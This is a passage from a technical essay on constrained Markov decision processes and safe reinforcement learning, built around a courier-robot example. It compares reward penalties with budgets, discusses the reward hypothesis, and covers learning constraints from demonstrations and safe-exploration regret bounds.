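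When no policy can obey a ban, the linear program is infeasible, but the penalised problem still has a solution. With the courier's long route closed, any penalty above 10 selects the middle route, which has the fewest expected visits to Plaza. Solving the two linear programs earlier, with risk minimised first, gave the same policy, but with penalties the solver gives no warning that the robot will sometimes break the rule.

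### Why penalties fail for most budgets

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls relying on a fixed penalty the "scalarization fallacy". If λ is the shadow price, the best constrained policy maximises the penalised reward. But so does some deterministic policy, because every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. If the budget requires randomisation, that deterministic policy can't be the constrained optimum, so solving the penalised MDP can give the wrong policy. The argument holds for any reward function on the same states and actions.

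At λ = 10, every mix of the robot's short and middle routes has a penalised value of 6. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its expected number of visits to Plaza is 0.1 + 0.3p, so every mix with p above 0.5 breaks the budget of 0.25. At λ = 9.9 the robot always takes the short route and visits Plaza 0.4 times on average. At λ = 10.1 it always takes the middle route, whose unpenalised value is 1.5 lower than that of the best mix within the budget.

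Szepesvári compares the constrained problem to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only random play is safe if the opponent can react. In the constrained problem, the opponent chooses λ and would raise it if the robot always took the short route.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the correct weights make the reward the same everywhere. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at its base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to base. The best policy always chooses between its two options with equal probability, so the agent spends a third of its time in each place.

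Suppose the agent earns 1 per step at the base and a fixed weight per step in each region. If both weights are below 1, it returns to base after every visit to a region, so it spends half its time there and can't spend a third in each region. If either weight is above 1, it settles in the region with the larger weight, or in either one if the weights are equal. The best policy under the constraints is optimal for this reward only if both weights are 1, but then every policy is optimal because the agent earns 1 per step whatever it does.

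Penalties can also fail to produce the best deterministic policy. Suppose again that the courier's middle route has a reward of 5.5, so that its value is 6 if the robot pushes in Plaza. This policy is then the best deterministic one for a budget of 0.1, but no penalty λ makes it optimal. The short route has a higher penalised value when λ is below 12.5, and the long route does when λ is above 12.5. At λ = 12.5, the short and long routes both have a penalised value of 5, while the middle route has 4.75.

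These failures matter only to a designer who has a particular budget in mind. Suppose that π maximises V − λN for some positive λ. Any other policy with a count no higher than N(π) has a value no higher than V(π), because otherwise its penalised reward would be higher than π's. So π is optimal for a budget of N(π). A designer who would accept 0, 0.1 or 0.4 visits to Plaza can find the best policy for each by adjusting λ.

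### Penalising the excess over the budget

A different kind of penalty depends on how far the expected count N exceeds the budget. The objective is then

V − ρ max(0, N − b).

For the courier with b = 0.25, each extra expected visit above the budget adds 10 to the value and incurs a penalty of ρ. Any ρ above 10 therefore makes the even mix of short and middle routes the only optimum.

The penalty needs the kink at N = b to keep the policy within the budget. If the penalty is instead ρ times the square of the excess, the best count is 0.25 + 5/ρ for any ρ above about 33. It is 0.30 for ρ = 100 and 0.255 for ρ = 1,000, so the policy always exceeds the budget slightly. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that smooth penalties typically match the constraint exactly only as ρ goes to infinity. Penalties with a kink can do so at a finite ρ, under additional conditions.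 The paper adds that large coefficients make learning noisier and can make the policy too cautious.

But this objective isn't a sum of rewards for states and actions, because the penalty for one more visit to Plaza depends on how often the robot visits Plaza in all its other possible runs. An ordinary MDP solver therefore can't use such a penalty directly.

### Mixing policies and changing the penalty

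The simplest way to make a fixed penalty work is to find the right λ, list the policies that tie for optimal at that λ, and mix them to use exactly the budget on average. But the mixing step enforces the same constraint that the penalty was meant to replace.

Primal-dual methods keep adjusting the penalty instead. After each round, they update it by a rule such as

λ ← max(0, λ + η(N − b)),

where N is the count of the current policy and η is a step size. Suppose that the courier starts with λ = 0 and η = 1 and always takes the best route for the current λ. It takes the short route for the first 67 rounds, each of which raises λ by 0.15. At λ = 10.05 it switches to the middle route, which lowers λ to 9.9, and from then on it alternates. The average count of these two policies is 0.25 and their average value is 8.5, as in the constrained optimum, but neither policy is optimal on its own.

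*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) proves that averaging works for a large class of problems, including constrained MDPs. One algorithm chooses the rewards and another chooses a policy for them. If both perform well enough over time, the average of the policies' occupancy measures approaches the optimum. With the paper's algorithms, the error after K rounds is at most proportional to 1/√K, so reducing this bound to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. To achieve the average occupancy measure, the agent can draw one of the stored policies at random for each run.

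Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating λ after training has finished. They treat λ as part of the state and train a policy that responds to any value of it. In the example with two regions, the weight on a neglected region rises until the agent goes there. If some policy meets all the requirements with slack and some technical conditions hold, the agent meets the requirements in the long run with probability 1. Its average reward is within an amount proportional to η of the best. The engineer can't stop the updates and keep the last policy, because there may be no policy in the sequence that is close to optimal.

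Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object that averages can hide violations during learning. The courier's policies alternate between exceeding the budget by 0.15 and staying 0.15 below it, so their violations sum to zero although every second policy breaks the limit. Letting violations cancel out may be acceptable for visits to a crowded square, but driving extra carefully tomorrow doesn't make up for a crash today. Müller and colleagues therefore sum only the positive violations.

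Their algorithm adds a bonus for random behaviour and a quadratic term in λ. The bonus makes the policy change gradually instead of jumping as λ changes. With a weight of 0.1 on the bonus, for example, raising λ from 10 to 10.1 lowers the courier's probability of taking the short route from 0.5 to 0.43 instead of to 0. Both terms shift the solution away from the true optimum, so their weights have to be small. Müller and colleagues prove that the total of the positive violations then grows more slowly than the number of runs, even if the transition probabilities are unknown at first. The proof again assumes that some policy has slack, so it doesn't cover hard bans.

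The relative speed of the updates also matters. Szepesvári recommends updating λ much faster than the policy, and points out that nearly all papers that use two speeds do the opposite. In a simulated problem with one state and two actions, the policy reached the correct even mix of the actions when it was updated slowly, but kept swinging between them when λ was updated slowly.

Another option is to record costs in the state, as with limits on single runs. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) combines this with a penalty on runs that exceed their limits. Depending on the form of the penalty, this is equivalent to limiting either the probability of a high total cost or the average cost in the worst runs.

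### Can one reward express every goal?

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that a single reward can express any goal. Szepesvári concludes that this is too limiting for problems with constraints on expected totals, because combining the rewards into one isn't enough to solve them. Szepesvári still recommends research on single rewards, because primal-dual methods can reuse the resulting algorithms.

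*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) replies by working out which goals the hypothesis covers. It describes a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories. It proves that a reward and a discount factor that may vary between transitions can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences carry over when the same step precedes two different histories.

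Budgets violate two of the standard axioms. One is independence, which requires that mixing two options equally with a third doesn't change which of them is better. With a budget of 0.25, the courier's operator prefers the middle route to the short one, because the short route is over the budget. Now suppose a coin toss first decides whether the robot takes the long route instead. The plan with the middle route then has a count of 0.05 and a value of 6, and the one with the short route has a count of 0.2 and a value of 7.5. Both are within the budget, so the operator now prefers the short route.

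The operator's preferences also violate continuity. The operator prefers the middle route to the long one, and the long one to the short one, so continuity requires some mix of the middle and short routes to be exactly as good as the long route. No such mix exists, because a mix with at least half the weight on the middle route is worth 7 or more, which is better than the long route, and any other mix is over the budget and therefore worse.

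A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the operator's preferences are unreasonable because they depend on a coin toss outcome that didn't occur. This criticism is fair for a single trip, but a budget often represents a limit on the total over many trips that all happen. If a thousand trips share a fixed limit and the state records the total so far, the limit becomes a hard ban in a larger MDP, and a single reward with a large penalty has the right optimal policies.

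Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly. They argue that the ranking of suboptimal policies matters because learning algorithms rarely find the exact optimum in complex environments. If only the optimum counted, the test would be trivial for deterministic stationary policies, because a designer could give a reward of 1 for each action the desired policy takes and 0 for every other action. However, the designer would already have to know that policy.

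Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a fixed weighted sum of them. Maximising one reward subject to a minimum on another does not give such a ranking if some policies exceed the minimum and others fall short, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Even a hard ban can fail the stricter test. Suppose the courier may also refuse the parcel, which earns nothing. Under a ban on Plaza, refusing is better than any policy that enters Plaza, however rarely. Now consider a policy that takes the long route except for a tiny probability of taking the short one. As that probability shrinks, the policy's value under any single reward approaches the value of the long route, which must be higher than the value of refusing. Once the probability is small enough, the reward therefore ranks this policy above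 refusing, even though it breaks the ban. A large penalty makes the right policy optimal but ranks some other policies wrongly.

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy and colleagues prove that no fixed reward has the same optimal policies as some of the problems they study. The title refers to a changing reward, so it isn't a defence of the hypothesis, though it may sound like one. Any algorithm that maximises a single reward can help to solve a constrained problem if something else keeps adjusting that reward.

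A more recent proposal replaces the single reward number with several components in strict order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) derives such rewards by dropping the continuity axiom on preferences. It shows that optimal policies then keep many of the convenient properties that they have in ordinary MDPs but lose in constrained MDPs. Such a reward suits a hard ban, where the first component penalizes visits to Plaza and the second is the ordinary reward. It can't express a budget of 0.25, because preferences with a strict order of priority still satisfy independence.

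### A user study

Svegliato and colleagues give two practical reasons against putting ethical rules into the reward. First, small changes to a reward can cause large changes in behaviour, as with the courier's sudden switch at λ = 10. Second, a combined reward needs an exchange rate between quantities that may have no common unit, such as seconds of driving time and danger to pedestrians.

Svegliato and colleagues also compared the two approaches in a user study. Seven experts in planning and robotics, who knew MDPs but had no background in ethics, received a model of a self-driving car that must reach an office from any starting point. The car could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic, and it could drive at high speed in light traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic at most once in expectation. Each expert enforced these rules twice, in random order, once by changing the reward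 and once by defining duties, penalties and a tolerance for a constraint.

With the constraint, every expert produced an optimal policy that met the requirements, with exactly one expected violation. With the reward, most policies either broke the limit or were slower than necessary. Development took an average of 24 minutes with the constraint and 45 with the reward.

The theory predicts this difference in quality. "At most once in expectation" is a budget, and a fixed reward generally can't single out the best policy when the budget requires randomisation, so even highly skilled experts could have struggled with the reward. A study with only hard bans would have been a fairer test of which method is easier to use, because a large enough penalty would then have worked.

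The time difference is weaker evidence. With only seven participants, a single expert who took two and a half hours longer with the reward could account for the whole gap between the averages. Seven people also can't be split evenly between the two task orders, and by the second task each participant already knew the car and its rules. The researchers who ran the study had also designed the constraint method.

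## What if the rules or the dynamics must be learned?

The experts in the user study knew the rules and the model of the car. A designer may have only recordings of people following unwritten rules, or only a log of past trips from which to estimate the transition probabilities.

### Inferring bans from demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry start from a known MDP with a known reward, which may be as simple as minus the distance travelled, and look for the bans that best explain a set of recorded runs. Each candidate ban has an indicator feature that equals 1 for state-action pairs that break the ban and 0 otherwise. There is one indicator for each state, action and other feature, such as speeding, so the method can compare a ban on a place directly with a ban on a type of move.

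The comparison needs a model of how people behave. For deterministic transitions, Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model, in which the probability of a run is proportional to e^R, where R is the run's total reward. People usually choose good runs but sometimes choose worse ones, and the model assumes nothing else about them. A ban removes all runs that break it, which makes the remaining runs likelier. If a fraction m of the expected runs would break the ban, N recorded runs that all obey it become

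(1/(1−m))^N

times as likely. The best single ban is therefore the one with the largest m among those that no recorded run breaks.

For example, suppose that without any bans, we would expect half of all walkers in a park to cross the lawn and 1% to pass behind a shed, but none of 20 recorded walkers does either. A ban on the lawn makes the recordings about a million times as likely, while a ban on the path behind the shed makes them only 1.2 times as likely, so the recordings are almost no evidence of whether that path is banned.

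If any combination of bans were allowed, the most likely explanation would forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do. Scobee and Sastry instead add one ban at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. Finding the best set of i bans is NP-hard, but after i steps this greedy method has removed at least a fraction 1 − ((i−1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set would remove. That fraction is 75% for two bans and 70% for three, and it never falls below 63%. This guarantees that the chosen bans fit the recordings well, but not that the demonstrators were actually following them.

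The method measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded and predicted runs, and stops when the next ban would reduce it by less than a chosen threshold. A ban reduces the divergence by −ln(1−m), where m is the fraction it excludes of the runs expected under the bans found so far. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used, a ban must exclude more than 9.5% of those expected runs, however many runs are recorded.

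In a test on a 9-by-9 grid, a simulated agent moves in eight directions from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right one and prefers short routes. From 100 demonstrations, the method identified bans on a feature, an action and several states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right rarely makes that move even when it is allowed.

False alarms were more common with few demonstrations. If 10% of runs cross a permitted square, the probability that every demonstration misses it is 0.35 with ten demonstrations and about 0.00003 with a hundred.

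In a second experiment, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry learned the reward from walks without the obstacle, divided the floor into one-foot squares and looked only for forbidden squares. The method found the obstacle but did not mark all of its squares, because forbidding some of them already made visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three free squares as forbidden. With a lower threshold, the method would have found more of the obstacle but might have made more mistakes.

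### Rules that leave no trace

If demonstrators have no reason to break a rule, they behave the same with or without it, so no number of recordings can reveal it. For an optimal demonstrator, this applies to any rule that the best policy already obeys. The courier's ban on waiting in Plaza is an example, since waiting there earns nothing and pushing earns 5.

The missing rule becomes a problem when the task changes. If a shop starts paying the robot 6 to wait in Plaza and display an advertisement, the robot will wait there if it learned its rules from the old recordings. Demonstrations of several tasks reduce this risk, because a rule that makes no difference in one task may matter in another. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a method that looks for a single constraint that explains experts' behaviour under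 several known rewards.

The opposite mistake is to treat a preference as a rule. Walkers who avoid a shady path because they like the sun behave as if the path were closed. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) therefore sorts recordings into groups, learns separate reward weights for each group and infers only the bans that all groups share.

Different sets of rules can also explain the same recordings equally well. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the usual aim as finding the smallest set that makes the recordings most likely. Choosing the smallest set is a convention, and nothing in the recordings shows that this set is the true one.

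### Soft constraints and random transitions

One recorded violation is enough to stop the method of Scobee and Sastry from inferring a ban. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, avoid this by learning a penalty for each feature. They adjust each penalty in proportion to

(expected feature count under the current model) − (average feature count in the recordings).

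If the model's runs cross the lawn more often than people do, the penalty for crossing it rises. An occasional violation in the recordings only makes the final penalty smaller. The method also allows random transitions.

To compare penalties with bans, Glazier and colleagues convert a penalty w into a probability that the transition is forbidden,

1 / (1 + e^(−(w−σ)/σ)),

where σ measures the spread of the rewards. A penalty of zero still gives a probability of 0.27, so this number is better read as a score.

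On the grid with hard bans and deterministic moves, a cutoff of 0.6 on this score gave better results than the earlier method with few demonstrations and similar results with many. Glazier and colleagues then used random grids where each move failed 10% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. Each violation carried a penalty of 50, compared with 4 for a straight move. False alarms and missed rules both became much rarer with more demonstrations. When they ignored errors of up to 0.2 in the score, the method almost never added a rule that didn't exist.

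All these demonstrations were simulated, so the tests don't show how well the method works when human demonstrators make errors. The learned rules are also fixed penalties, which can't reproduce a budget that requires randomisation.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) keeps the rules separate from the reward but allows some risk. Its rule for a dangerous state caps the probability of entering that state in any one transition. The method picks the lowest cap that no recorded action exceeds. If recorded couriers take the middle and long routes but never the short one, the cap for Plaza is 0.125, which rules out the short route. The cap also has a minimum value, so that every state from which the dangerous state is reachable keeps at least one permitted action.

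In a test with 100 simulated demonstrations and a 10% chance of slipping at each move, the first five inferred rules were correct. The sixth was wrong, and the method missed the bans outside the area the demonstrations covered.

### An extended linear program

If the transition probabilities are unknown, a learner can estimate them from past runs. For each transition, it computes an estimate p̂(s′|s,a) and an error margin β(s,a,s′), which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. The confidence set consists of all transition probabilities within these margins, which are wide enough for the set to contain the true probabilities with high probability.

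A program that chooses both a policy and a model from this set has products of unknowns, because the flow equations multiply P(s′|s,a) by x(s,a). Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, remove them by giving each product its own variable:

zₜ(s,a,s′) = P(s′|s,a) xₜ(s,a).

This is the probability that the process is in s at step t, takes action a and moves to s′. The flow equations then only require that the total flow into each state at one step equals the total flow out of it at the next. The confidence set adds two inequalities for each transition,

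(p̂ − β) Σ zₜ(s,a,y) ≤ zₜ(s,a,s′) ≤ (p̂ + β) Σ zₜ(s,a,y),

where the sums run over all next states y. Everything is linear again, and dividing the variables by the appropriate sums gives both the policy and the chosen model. *DOPE* (2021), a later paper on safe exploration, uses the same construction.

The disadvantage is that the program can be much larger. If any state can follow any other, the warehouse model, with 10,000 states and 5 actions, needs 500 million variables for each step instead of 50,000. Efroni and colleagues also give a version with the ordinary number of variables. It treats the estimates p̂ as exact and accounts for the uncertainty by lowering every cost slightly, but its guarantee is weaker for large models.

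### Optimism and pessimism

The extended program is optimistic, because it selects whichever plausible model gives the highest value. Suppose that an engineer knows everything about the courier except the short route's probability of leading to Plaza, which the data place between 0.4 and 0.6. The true probability is 0.5 and the budget is 0.25. The table shows what happens if the engineer plans with different values and the robot takes the middle route on all other trips:

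| Assumed probability | Share of trips by the short route | Actual expected visits | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (optimistic) | 0.68 | 0.30 | 9.05 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 8.50 |
| 0.6 (pessimistic) | 0.39 | 0.22 | 8.18 |

The optimistic plan exceeds the budget, while the pessimistic plan gives up 0.32 of reward. But the optimistic robot takes the short route more often, so it more quickly collects the data that correct its mistake.

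Efroni and colleagues prove that, over K runs, the reward lost relative to the best permitted policy and the sum of the positive violations both grow like √K, apart from logarithmic factors. The average positive violation per run therefore falls like 1/√K.

A pessimistic learner must satisfy the limit under every plausible model. The extended program can't ensure this because it selects only one model. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead uses an ordinary linear program with the estimated probabilities. It raises every cost enough to cover the estimation errors, and raises the reward of rarely tried actions so that the learner still explores.

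Sometimes the limit is uncertain, as for a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, estimate limits from noisy observations and face the same choice, because a cautious estimate reduces violations but can also reduce reward. Their bounds on lost reward and violations again grow like √K, but in the violation bound, slack in some runs can offset violations in others.

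### Staying within the limit while learning

At the start, a pessimistic learner has no data to show that any policy is safe. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that it knows one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and knows that cost. The learner follows this policy until a pessimistic estimate of the policy's cost falls below the midpoint between its known cost and the limit. After that, it chooses the most promising policy whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. With high probability, no policy it uses breaks the limit, and the lost reward still grows only like √K.

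Mixing with a safe policy allows exploration even earlier. If the courier knows nothing about the short route, the worst case is that it always leads to Plaza, which gives a discounted count of 0.8. The long route has a count of 0. Taking the short route with probability 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31, therefore keeps the expected count within the limit of 0.25 from the first trip. A single trip on the short route may still exceed the limit, so "zero violation" in these papers means only that every policy meets the limit on the expected count.

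The slack of the known policy determines how much the learner can explore. If the courier's only known policy has a count of 0.24, the same calculation allows the short route on less than 2% of trips. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, therefore first search for a policy with more slack, while mixing in the known one to keep every run's expected cost within the limit. If d is the slack of the known policy and ρ the largest slack of any policy, the reward lost over K runs grows like

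√K/ρ + 1/(dρ),

apart from logarithmic factors and the size of the model. They also prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can improve on how this depends on K, d and ρ. The rewards may change arbitrarily between runs, but the transition probabilities and expected costs must stay the same.

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a corresponding bound of √K/d + 1/d². With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and K = 1,000,000 runs, the expressions equal 11,000 for the new method and 110,000 for the older one.

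*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends zero violation to problems with several rewards. The limits may apply to the expected total cost over a run or to the expected cost at a single step. One of the paper's two algorithms explores safely before anyone has chosen weights for the rewards, then computes a policy for any weighting without further trials. Both algorithms assume a known safe policy with known costs. If only the costs are unknown, the learner can estimate them without breaking the limits. If the policy is unknown too, the total violation is at most a constant, however long learning continues.

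*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) also assumes only that a strictly safe policy exists. Its method's total violation stays nearly constant, even though later runs can't offset earlier violations. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) considers the policy that the learner finally returns. Its stricter criterion requires this policy to satisfy the limit with no violation, but the runs used for learning may still violate it. That may be enough for an engineer who can train in a simulator, but training on public roads requires the limits to hold from the start.

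Jiang and Ye assume a simulator that can sample any state-action pair. Their algorithm repeatedly solves the occupancy program and adjusts the remaining budgets to the samples. The number of samples needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε instead of the usual 1/ε². But for problems without budgets, their bound also grows with the fourth power of the number of states, whereas the best worst-case bound grows linearly. With 100 states, their bound is therefore smaller only when ε is extremely small.

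### Why state bans are fragile

These zero-violation guarantees require a policy with slack, so they don't cover hard bans. Under the mixing rule, for example, a courier with a budget of zero can never take an untested route, so it can't learn whether that route is safe.

Finite data can't prove that a transition is impossible. If a transition has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent trials is (1−p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, since ln 20 is about 3. After 1,000 trips by the long route without a visit to Plaza, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a visit is still about 0.003.

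A learner needs even wider margins to cover all transitions at once. In the confidence set of Yu, Lee and colleagues, the margin for a transition that has never occurred is

14 ln(HSAK/δ) / (3(n−1)),

where H is the number of steps in a run, S the number of states, A the number of actions, K the number of runs and δ sets the permitted probability of error. With H = 10, S = 100, A = 5, K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin after 1,000 trials is about 0.086.

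No policy can satisfy a ban that must hold under every model in such a set, because any action might lead to the forbidden state. An optimistic program assumes that unseen transitions are impossible when this allows a better solution. It therefore permits a dangerous action until that action has caused an accident. Usually it takes several accidents, because after only one, a probability of zero is still within the margin of error.

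Real but tiny leaks have the same effect. Suppose the courier's long route led to Plaza once in a million trips, which is too rare to detect in a few thousand trips. Banning Plaza would then leave no permitted policy, whereas without the leak the ban only lowers the value by 5. A budget of 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ would still permit the long route, with almost exactly the same value as before.

A small budget is therefore more robust, but even small probabilities of entering the forbidden state add up in long tasks. If every action leads to the forbidden state with probability at most ε, the expected discounted number of visits after the start is at most γε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.003, this bound is about 0.3. Reducing it to 0.01 would take almost 30,000 trials of every action in every state, none leading to the forbidden state, even with the simple 3/n rule.

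For a hard ban, the designer has to know that certain transitions can't happen, and observed trips alone can't show this. Even if a transition never occurs in a thousand trips, its probability may not be zero. The designer can set it to zero in the model if, for example, a locked gate blocks the way.

### When there are too many states to list

Even with known dynamics, a large program may take too long to solve. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) describes linear programs as hard to solve even for small models, although the programs for 262,000 state-action pairs mentioned earlier took only ten minutes. Its method alternates between two easier problems. One is an MDP without the budgets, with an extra term that keeps the solution close to the previous one. The other finds the nearest point that satisfies the budgets,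 ignoring the flow equations. If some policy meets the budgets, the two solutions converge to the same point. If none does, the method detects this and finds a policy that violates them as little as possible. It reaches medium accuracy quickly.

This method still stores a number for every state-action pair. For larger problems, researchers have to assume structure that lets a learner generalise from the states it has seen. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) assumes that a few learned features can describe the transition probabilities. Its guarantees limit the total constraint violation during learning, but they don't ensure that each run is safe.

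For continuous states, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) assumes that the dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known limits on how fast. Data from one state therefore narrow the estimates for nearby states too. The paper's theory also assumes Gaussian noise, which gives every region of the state space some probability after every action. No policy can then satisfy a hard ban on any region, so only budgets are usable.

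When the rules are also unknown, a classifier can replace the list of candidate bans. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* trains a classifier to separate the states the learner visits from those the expert visits, and uses it as the constraint.

All of this makes it less certain how much a rule lowers the best value. In the courier example, if the probability is known only to be between 0.4 and 0.6, the best value without the budget is between 9.6 and 10.4, and the budget lowers it by between 0.83 and 2.06. Calculating the exact reduction, 1.5, requires the exact probability.

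Approximate training may not provide even this range. The value of a trained policy is only a lower bound on the best achievable value, and the difference between two lower bounds does not bound the difference between the best values. If training reaches 9.5 without the budget and 8.4 with it, the budget appears to reduce the reward by 1.1. If training without the budget reaches only 8, and training with it still reaches 8.4, the budget appears to increase the reward. An upper bound would require numbers v(s) that satisfy the Bellman inequalities in every state, and nobody can check these one by one when there are too many states to list.
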